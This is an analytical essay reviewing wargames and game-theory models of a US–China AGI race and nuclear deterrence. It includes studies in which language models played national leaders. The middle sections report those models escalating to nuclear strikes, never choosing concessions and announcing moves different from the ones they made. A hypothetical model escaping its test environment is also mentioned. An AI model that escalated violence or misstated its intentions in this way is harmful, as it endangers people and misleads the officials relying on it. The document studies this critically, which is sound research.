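Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that expense, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that follow mobile launchers, underwater drones that trail submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker and cannot keep up. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the side with better AI could outbuild its rival.

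A tenfold saving is a lot to expect. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and another 21 or 22 percent on administration. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving has to come from cheaper production, which Pimpale also expects because much of the price of a part such as a star tracker covers design and testing, but he offers less evidence for this.

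Even if Pimpale is right, the satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and China would see many of them go up, so it would have time to respond after the leader developed AGI. It could build more missiles and submarines, but Pimpale expects this to work only until the leader can counter each new missile for less than the missile's price. China could also seek a treaty limiting interceptors, though he doubts the leader would have much reason to sign.

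Goldstein and Salib describe more drastic measures. A frightened government could let more officers order a launch, or set up a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, since enough explosions might ruin the global climate. All of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely. They are also more plausible than an ultimatum, because most of them protect the arsenal even if Washington ignores them.

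Delaney's list of ways to stop an American AI project includes tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would burn out electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is far less likely to use these than cyberattacks. A high-altitude explosion might appeal to China because the blast itself would kill few people and could set American AI back by years. But American commanders would see nuclear missiles coming and might retaliate before they knew where the missiles would explode.

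### Would anyone believe the threat?

Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake for a nuclear threat to be believable. China could have much more at stake in an AGI race. But if China attacked, the United States would retaliate, so Beijing would be accepting certain destruction to avoid possible domination.

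Suppose a nuclear war would lose China 100 points and American domination would lose it 60, and Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that AGI will lead to domination. China would then expect to lose 30 points by letting the project finish and 100 by going to war. Beijing has no reason to carry out its threat, and Washington can work that out. Even if domination were certain, China would lose less by giving in.

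Beijing could rationally run a smaller risk, however. If some dangerous move were sure to stop the project, China should accept up to a 30 percent chance that it led to war instead:

0.5 × 60 = 0.3 × 100

A nuclear alert can be an escalation move, because it creates a risk of war without anyone choosing war. One point in the interview excerpts Rodriguez highlights is that Russia can always take steps that add to the risk of nuclear escalation or an accident, which limits American leverage over it. China could do the same. But Washington can also raise its alert level, and then both governments face a larger risk than either intended.

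An explicit threat of all-out war over AGI is hard to believe unless the state making it thinks domination is worse than destruction. Some leaders might think so, since they could expect to lose their own lives along with their country's independence. A US president who believed such a threat from China might still not comply, and might instead speed up the AGI project or attack China's missiles first.

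### The thin record of human play

Hardly anyone has tested this argument with human players, so there is almost no evidence on how people respond to a nuclear threat over an AI lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams used nuclear weapons in "a few" games of Intelligence Rising, but don't say who used them, against what targets, whether a threat came first, or what happened next. RAND's Two Moonshots had no Chinese team that could threaten the Americans, and the missiles in the AI Futures game were conventional.

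*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes Azure Dragon, a human game about nuclear use between the United States and China run by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. The game, which did not involve an AI lead, took place in October 2025 with 15 players from policy, political and defense backgrounds. It begins in 2030, three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. About 20,000 Chinese troops are ashore, China has disabled an American aircraft carrier, and the United States has less than 40 percent of some of the munitions and fuel it needs. Beijing has dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and American forces are one step below their highest alert.

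In the first of four turns, the American team moved nuclear-capable aircraft to South Korea and Japan. The Chinese team replied by threatening Guam, warning America's allies that hosting such aircraft made them nuclear targets, and test-launching a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile. It repeatedly ignored the American alerts because it thought Washington lacked the resolve to act on them. The Chinese signals apparently had more effect. In the third turn, the American team discussed China's red lines and decided not to attack the mainland or use nuclear weapons on the beachhead.

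That restraint lasted one turn. With its munitions and jet fuel almost gone, the American team ordered bombers to hit Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with nuclear bombs and missiles. The game ended there. Chinese players said afterwards that they would have retaliated, possibly with nuclear explosions over air bases in the continental United States, and nothing suggested that they would have given up.

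Keay and Peters conclude that the two sides could keep a nuclear war limited, but they also say that a large-scale nuclear exchange would have followed if play had continued. Nobody made a move after the American strike, so the game supports neither claim. It is better evidence about what drove the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Americans used them when they were running out of everything else, and the Chinese players never seriously considered using them first because they were winning and believed time was on their side. In a race for AGI, a Chinese team that was behind would believe that it was losing and that time was against it.

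The assumptions also had a large influence on nuclear threats and use. In a survey, all the participants agreed that a side facing imminent conventional defeat could be justified in using a nuclear weapon first, and the scenario had put the American team on course for such a defeat.

In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (2026), Keay and Peters then gave the data to GPT-5.1 and had it play both sides in 100 runs of each of four scenarios. In the baseline, China won 32 percent of the runs and the United States won 21 percent. The United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5 percent, China did so in about 15 percent, and 2 percent ended in catastrophic escalation. When the United States had more theater nuclear weapons (those intended for use within the region), it won 35 percent, and China's rate of first use fell to about 10 percent. When the United States opened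 with a nuclear strike on the invasion force, it won about a quarter of the runs, and the share ending in a general nuclear exchange rose to 13.7 percent, which does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 100.

The paper presents these results as support for a larger American theater arsenal, but a fall from 15 to 10 percent is small for samples of 100. If the extra weapons made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. China's share of victories fell further, from 32 to 19 percent, and chance is a less likely explanation for that. A more serious problem is that one model, GPT-5.1, generated all the runs while following the paper's theory of limited nuclear war. More runs would measure more precisely how GPT-5.1 applies that theory, but they would not test whether the theory is right.

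### Language models as rival leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let models command simulated nuclear forces. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that opened with an invasion, and one that opened with a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the fourteen simulated days.

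Nuclear attacks were rare among models trained to be safe and helpful. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none. In the neutral scenario, they made up 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. Because eight nations acted every day, that averages 1.2 nuclear actions per run, though a few runs may account for most of them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time. It justified one attack by noting that many countries had such weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

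In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in a much harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its real one, which could differ. Both sides acted at the same time.

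The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven more ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The ten nuclear options ran from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centers. The models saw each option's description but not the number Payne had assigned to it.

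At least one side made a nuclear signal of some kind in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic attack, meaning attack on major cities, in 76 percent. For each model, the share of its games that reached each level was as follows:

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
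|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The ladder ranks a threat to cities above a strike on a military target, so a game in which a model only made the threat may count as nuclear use. This probably changes the count little. Payne mentions only three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from games with no actual nuclear use, models would still have used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games.

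No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory move they chose was returning to starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less violence.

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, and after only 18 percent of those at the level of a tactical strike or higher. Counter-escalation was more common. Judging whether the nuclear moves made things worse would require the de-escalation rate after conventional attacks. But if Beijing expected an alert or an ultimatum to make Washington stop its AGI project, a 25 percent success rate would be low given the risk.

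### Deadlines and rules

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when victory would go to whoever held more territory, but half of them ended well before then because one side gained a decisive lead. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of six with a deadline.

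GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to ignore its threats. In one game it spent 18 turns mostly holding back, and on its next-to-last turn announced an escalation that it didn't carry out. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack for the final turn. GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes instead. A government that has ignored many empty warnings could also dismiss a real one.

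A race for AGI has a deadline, the day the rival finishes. Payne's closest scenario to this is a contest over the last accessible deposits of rare minerals, which will decide technological leadership for a generation. Whoever controls more territory after 15 turns gets everything. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in both of its games in this scenario. On the last turn of one of them, Gemini threatened the other side's cities and said, "We will not accept a future of obsolescence".

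Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. In one scenario, each leader's briefing says that the enemy may launch a nuclear attack within hours and that failing to strike first means certain destruction. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario, roughly following its briefing. Isolating the deadline's effect would require running the same dispute with and without one.

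GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were accidents. Under the rules, each nuclear move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of landing one to three steps higher than intended, and the opponent never learned that this was an accident. At 10 percent, ten nuclear moves have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one accident. The rate is invented, but repeated alerts can add up to a serious risk even when each one seems fairly safe.

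The scoring also discouraged backing down. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded as much, and no settlement could leave both sides better off. A nuclear exchange wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A threat to cities gained its full value in territory only after one side had used a tactical weapon, so a player who wanted to make effective threats had a reason to use one first.

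The rules don't fully explain how far models escalated, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal. The rules may still matter, since safety-trained models rarely used nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' simulation, which had no territorial score rewarding the more violent move. That simulation also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

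### What the models say about leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data only about language models. They see wargames as a way to study how people with careers, fears and professional habits decide under pressure, which requires human players. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from a literature full of threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. The training data rarely includes officials' private doubts.

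This objection is convincing as far as prediction goes. American officials in the Cold War games almost never used nuclear weapons, even when designers tried to tempt them. In the Hoover Institution's comparison, models and national security experts made some different choices in the same crisis. Payne himself wants researchers to calibrate models against known patterns of human reasoning before relying on the results.

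AI Frontiers says that no leader would hand the nuclear decision to a machine. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions, and a 2024 American law calls for keeping humans involved. AI Frontiers treats as a greater concern AI-guided weapons that cut the time a leader has to judge an incoming attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That would make every alert more dangerous, because the other side would have less time to find out whether it was only an alert or the start of an attack.

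A model without launch authority can still influence a leader. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to rely on a model's advice and approve its proposals with little thought. If a president's staff asked a model for options two weeks before China was due to finish an AGI, and the model behaved like the ones in Payne's tournament, its list might include several kinds of nuclear signal but no concessions.

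Games between models can also show which rules matter, because they are inexpensive to repeat. Researchers could rerun Payne's contest over minerals hundreds of times, removing the deadline in some games and rewarding a settlement in others, and then give human teams the few versions in which the change made a large difference. Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and search the notes afterwards. This could make it practical to run a game still missing from the research, in which a Chinese team fears for its deterrent and an American team has to decide whether to stop.

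## Why the same patterns recur

Teams in simulated AI crises often put off serious negotiation until the end, break some of the agreements they reach, and attack a rival that is about to finish. One explanation is that the situation rewards escalation, so almost any government in it would behave this way. Another is that players arrive with beliefs about AGI that make escalation look sensible. The rules of the games could also be the cause, for example because everyone knows when the last turn is coming.

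If the situation causes these patterns, changing the stakes should change what teams do, and who is playing should matter little. If players' beliefs cause them, groups with different beliefs should behave differently even with the same briefing. If the rules cause them, the same people in the same crisis should escalate less when the organizers stop announcing which turn is the last.

### What the situation rewards

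Game theory helps separate the situation from the people in it, because the players in a mathematical model have no careers, fears or personal views of China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Here, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Washington gains by sabotaging a Chinese project even if Beijing leaves American ones alone, and it loses by holding back if Beijing is already sabotaging them.

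Another RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the payoffs for a closely related choice, whether to hurry. Two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI, and hurrying raises a country's chance of getting it. If either hurries, both suffer a loss that represents the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

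Suppose getting AGI first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances, but a cautious country has only a 25 percent chance against one that races. One country's expected payoff then depends on the size of the shared danger:

| What happens | Danger of 10 | Danger of 30 | Danger of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 | 60 |
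| This country races alone | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| This country is cautious alone | 30 | 10 | −40 |

With a danger of 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (70 against 60) or races (50 against 30), so both race and get 50 each. If both held back, they would get 60 each.

With a danger of 30, a country that expects its rival to be cautious should be cautious too, since 60 is more than 50. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race. The change comes when the danger exceeds what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival, which is 20 points here:

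(0.5 − 0.25) × (100 − 20) = 20

Game theorists call the second case a coordination game or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual framing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

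In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a country that is confident enough that its rival will show restraint too. In this example, the chance of that must exceed the gain from racing divided by the danger. The threshold is two in three with a danger of 30, and one in four with a danger of 80. A team in a crisis game that has just caught its rival stealing a model could easily put the chance below both thresholds.

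The last column also shows how two sensible governments could race toward an outcome both expect to be terrible. If each is sure that the other will race, racing brings −20 and holding back brings −40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region", where players race despite expecting a net loss because coming second would be worse. It argues that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in the RAND model, when the danger is 80, a pause can work with the same payoffs if inspections convince each side that the other will stop.

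Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless project is as dangerous as two, so a country adds no danger by joining a race already under way. If each reckless project instead adds 30 points of danger, two racing countries each get 60 − 60 = 0, while a country that stays cautious against a racing rival gets 40 − 30 = 10. Caution is then better whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows the costs of superintelligence to exceed the benefits of winning, and uses its model to find how high those costs must be before a pause serves a state's own interest.

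Intelligence Rising is closer to this second version, because every team that deploys radically transformative AI has to make its own safety roll. Yet no team took the facilitator's offer to wait. If players had cared only about the shared danger, some would probably have waited. They probably thought living under a rival's AI would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

### When the choice comes round again

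Governments can change their minds every month, and repetition often helps in game theory because a player who cheats today can be punished tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one version, both stay cautious until either of them races, and from then on both race for good. If caution and racing bring the same ordinary profits in the meantime, a country should stay cautious as long as

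c > r × g

where c is the shared danger, r is the chance that AGI arrives in the current round, and g is the gain from racing against a cautious rival. With a danger of 10 and a gain of 20, the condition holds while r is below 50 percent. So two countries that would certainly race in a single round could restrain each other through a long series of rounds in which AGI was unlikely to arrive.

The model keeps r the same in every round. In a real race, r would presumably rise and restraint would break down near the end. Restraint might break down well before then, because each government could see the breakdown coming and would not want to be the last to start racing. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising remember a roughly similar pattern, in which promises mattered less as the top of the technology tree got closer.

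Root gets a less hopeful result. He adds repeated rounds, AGI "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike to his model, and finds that each increases the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The two results can both hold because punishment works only if the other side notices the cheating and the cheater is still weak enough to punish. A decisive weapon makes the cheater too strong to punish, so further rounds only add opportunities to attack.

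Cooperation becomes possible again in Root's last extension, where the dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI build up over time. He finds that these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, or keeping AGI from spreading. The RAND models support the same conclusion, which gives organizers a way to test the situational explanation. If that explanation is right, teams should cooperate more when the briefing makes the shared danger larger and the prize smaller.

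The two models show that, given certain payoffs, late escalation doesn't require foolish or warlike leaders. They aren't evidence about how governments behave, and the players disagree about whether AGI would produce those payoffs.

### What players believe before they sit down

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises had the same information but disagreed about the benefits and risks, and the disagreements that Predd and colleagues report closely match the quantities in the model. Players argued about how much better it would be to get AGI first than second, how much time was left (which determines r), and whether China or the technology was the greater threat (which determines how c compares with g). In effect, the players who wanted to get ahead of China and those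 who preferred an understanding with Beijing were using different columns of the table.

One unworried government is enough to start a race. Suppose Beijing puts the danger at 30 and Washington puts it at 10. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this, so it races too, because its payoff would be 30 from racing and 10 from holding back. This is roughly why the cautious Chinese team in the AI Futures game failed to get a pause.

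*Against racing to AGI* makes a related objection to the prisoner's dilemma. In the one-shot models, neither country's choice can affect the other's, but the paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A leader who believes this has a reason for restraint that the payoff table leaves out, while one who believes that Beijing will race regardless sees no such reason and may, by racing, provoke the race he expected.

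Two Moonshots is the best evidence in the exercises that beliefs matter, but its players weren't assigned their beliefs at random. Someone who already wanted to confront China may have found the first-mover argument attractive for that reason. RAND's method also favors this kind of finding, since its analysts search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on. In RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, about an engineered pandemic, Shenk and colleagues again found that recommendations consistently depended on players' judgments, such as whether AI merely adds to biological threats or transforms them. Analysts can't use the notes to measure the effect of a fixed two-hour session, because the notes contain no other kind of session to compare it with.

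### Who gets invited

If players' beliefs drive escalation, then who takes part partly explains why the same patterns recur. The Day After games are meant for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but these games and Intelligence Rising have attracted many people who already cared about AI. The AI Futures exercise is likely to put off anyone who finds its starting forecast absurd. The Berlin games of the 1960s, by contrast, drew on officials whose jobs already involved the Soviet Union.

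Bias in recruitment can have a large effect on what groups recommend. Suppose 20 percent of senior officials believe that the first country to get AGI will keep a lasting advantage. In randomly chosen groups of twelve, believers would be in the majority less than once in 200 groups. If believers were more likely to accept an invitation, and so made up half of all participants, they would be in the majority in about 39 percent of groups. A reader who saw only the recommendations might conclude that the crisis itself pushes officials toward aggressive measures.

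The same bias could make other groups calmer, if people who fear losing control of AI are also more likely to accept.

### How the rules could do it

Four ordinary rules could each produce late escalation without any help from the situation or the players' beliefs.

The first reason is that players know when the game will end. If two players know they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly five times, neither has any reason to cooperate in the fifth round, because no later round remains in which to punish defection. Both therefore expect defection in the fifth round whatever happens in the fourth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human players seldom reason that far ahead, but they do notice when the session will end, and they won't have to deal with the aftermath as a real president would after bombing a data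 center.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, complain more broadly that games give players a strong bias toward action, contrary to reality. People who spend an afternoon in a simulated crisis usually want to do something in it. An American team that waited for four hours might have advised the president well, but its players would have been bored.

Knowing when the game will end shouldn't ruin every agreement. In the stag hunt version of the race, caution is stable even in the last round, because each country prefers it as long as the other is cautious. Cooperation unravels backward from the last round only when the danger is smaller than the gain from racing. A team that is very afraid of AGI should therefore keep a treaty on the last turn if it trusts its partners. Treaties broken near the end would be useful to watch for, since they would mean that the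 teams either didn't fear AGI very much or didn't trust each other.

Secret actions can make a game look as if it is getting more violent when nobody's behavior has changed. Imagine that a team starts one covert operation every turn, and that each operation still hidden has a 20 percent chance of coming to light in any given turn. Its victim can expect this many discoveries:

| Turn | Expected discoveries |
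|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.74 |

The number more than triples, although the team is no more hostile on the sixth turn than on the first. If victims retaliate when they discover a hidden operation, the fighting will come late. The same could happen between real governments, so secrecy is partly a feature of the situation. The rules determine how quickly victims discover these operations and whether they learn of them one at a time or all at once.

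A single safety roll at deployment concentrates the danger in one moment. A team that has cut corners for hours loses nothing until it rolls, and a rival that fears the result has a last chance to prevent it in the turn before. If the rules instead allowed smaller accidents along the way, such as a model escaping from its test environment on turn two and causing a blackout on turn four, both teams would have a reason to talk about safety much earlier. The careless team could then still slow down without giving up the race.

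In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators asked parties to a treaty whether they wanted to cheat, which may have affected when cheating appeared as well as how often it happened. Teams usually reached their treaties late, so the question also came late, and the facilitators remembered the answers as late betrayals. A team that had been quietly breaking a promise since the second turn would have made less of an impression on them.

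The rules therefore explain when teams escalate better than they explain whether they do. If teams didn't know which turn was last, they might spread their attacks over the whole game without attacking less often.

### Humans and GPT-4 in the same crisis

One way to test the situational explanation is to put a very different player in the same crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes such a test, which the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in December 2023 using a scenario adapted from the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game. In the scenario, an American destroyer, the USS *Barry*, breaks down in the Taiwan Strait in 2026, and Chinese forces stop other American ships from reaching it.

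Two committees advised the American side. One consisted of people playing deputy cabinet officials. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4, a model long since superseded, which played each official and the committee as a whole. Both received the same background, instructions and news. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed wide sanctions, and reflagged merchant ships so it could escort them through the strait. It used diplomacy mainly to tell China which lines not to cross. GPT-4 proposed high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation. After China attacked an American satellite, GPT-4 looked into legal remedies, while the humans told Beijing they considered the attack an act of war.

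Against GPT-4, the China team attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. It backed down against the human committee, even though the humans had privately decided that the islands were impossible to defend and that they would not use force to hold them.

The committees differed even though the opening situation and the rules were the same, which supports the explanation based on players but doesn't show exactly which beliefs mattered. Some of the human players suspected that safety guardrails had made GPT-4 cautious, and Jaffer and Jones add that the prompt wording or the training data might have done so. Late in the game, GPT-4 responded to a Chinese buildup by signaling that it might escalate, so its caution depended slightly on the situation.

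The game is much weaker evidence that toughness works. Each committee played once. The China team was American, and it wasn't properly separated from the human committee's meetings, so it may have overheard how determined the humans were. A real government can't prove its resolve so easily, because Beijing has to wonder whether that government is bluffing. The same staff members played China in both games at once and may have enjoyed trying a different ending in each. Jaffer and Jones list the missing controls and the contact between the teams among the game's limitations.

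The human committee also overlooked some useful measures that GPT-4 suggested, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication plans. In the debriefing, the players said they would probably have considered these measures, and often adopted them, if an adviser had raised them. The committee's narrow focus on confrontation therefore came at least partly from which options occurred to the players under pressure, and better staff work might have changed it.

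### What an explicit goal changed

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory changed the instructions instead. Their AI players governed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

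In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives rather than the model's disposition.

League and Dawson's result seriously challenges the idea that language models are simply warlike, but it rests on a few runs of each version. In Payne's tournament, where nuclear use was common, the models had assigned goals and chose their moves from a menu. League and Dawson's models wrote their own moves and at first had no assigned goals. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

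The menu of options alone doesn't explain much of Payne's result. A player choosing from it at random would have picked a concession more than a quarter of the time, and the models never did. A menu could still make nuclear weapons seem more ordinary by listing them alongside diplomatic protests, and a model writing its own moves might not have thought of using nuclear weapons.

I'm less sure that an explicit goal should count as a rule. It is one for the designer, who can add or remove it with a sentence in the briefing. But some governments do have a fixed aim of settling a dispute on their own terms, as Beijing says it does about Taiwan. If Red's instruction describes a real government correctly, the violence it produced comes from the situation rather than the rules. Goals raise the same problem in AGI games. A team told to "win the race" may attack because of that phrase, while a team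 told to protect its country might find that a treaty protects it better. Organizers should at least report the exact wording of the goals they assign.

League and Dawson also found that their AI players sometimes ignored the situation. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson call this reciting instead of reasoning. Human players may do something similar when they play China and invade Taiwan, because that is the story they know. Such players would produce the same pattern in every game, and it would look just as if the situation had forced them to.

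### Separating the three explanations

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The runs would vary whether the model is assigned goals and whether it chooses moves from a menu or writes its own. This would show whether the assigned goals or the menu caused the escalation. It couldn't test what human players believe, so testing the other explanations would require a larger experiment with people.

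Weeks before the game, the organizers could privately ask every candidate how long the first country to get AGI would stay ahead. Half of the games would use only people who expect a lasting lead, and the other half only people who don't. Asking early matters because players questioned afterwards may adjust their beliefs to fit what they did.

To vary the situation, the briefing would state as fact in half of the games that a rival can match an AGI within six months, and in the other half that it can't do so for ten years. The facilitators' written rulings would have to agree with the briefing. The rules would also vary, with half of the games having an announced last turn and a prompt to defect after every treaty, and the other half stopping at a random point and having no prompt. All eight combinations would use the same map, roles and opening crisis. Facilitators wouldn't know the players'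 answers.

If the situation explains the pattern, teams told that a rival can catch up in six months should attack less, whatever they believed beforehand. If beliefs explain it, those who expected a lasting lead should attack more often, even when they are told it won't last. If the rules explain it, removing the last turn and the prompt should reduce late attacks and broken treaties among both kinds of players and under both briefings.

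More than one of these could happen. For example, teams might follow the briefing early on and return to their old beliefs once missiles had been launched. The timing of each attack would then be more informative than the total number of attacks.

If one of the three changes raised the share of games with an attack from 30 to 60 percent, 88 games, eleven for each combination, would give the organizers about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Testing whether two of the causes strengthen each other would take roughly four times as many games. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games, so the version with human players would have to be short, and it would help to test the rules with language models first.
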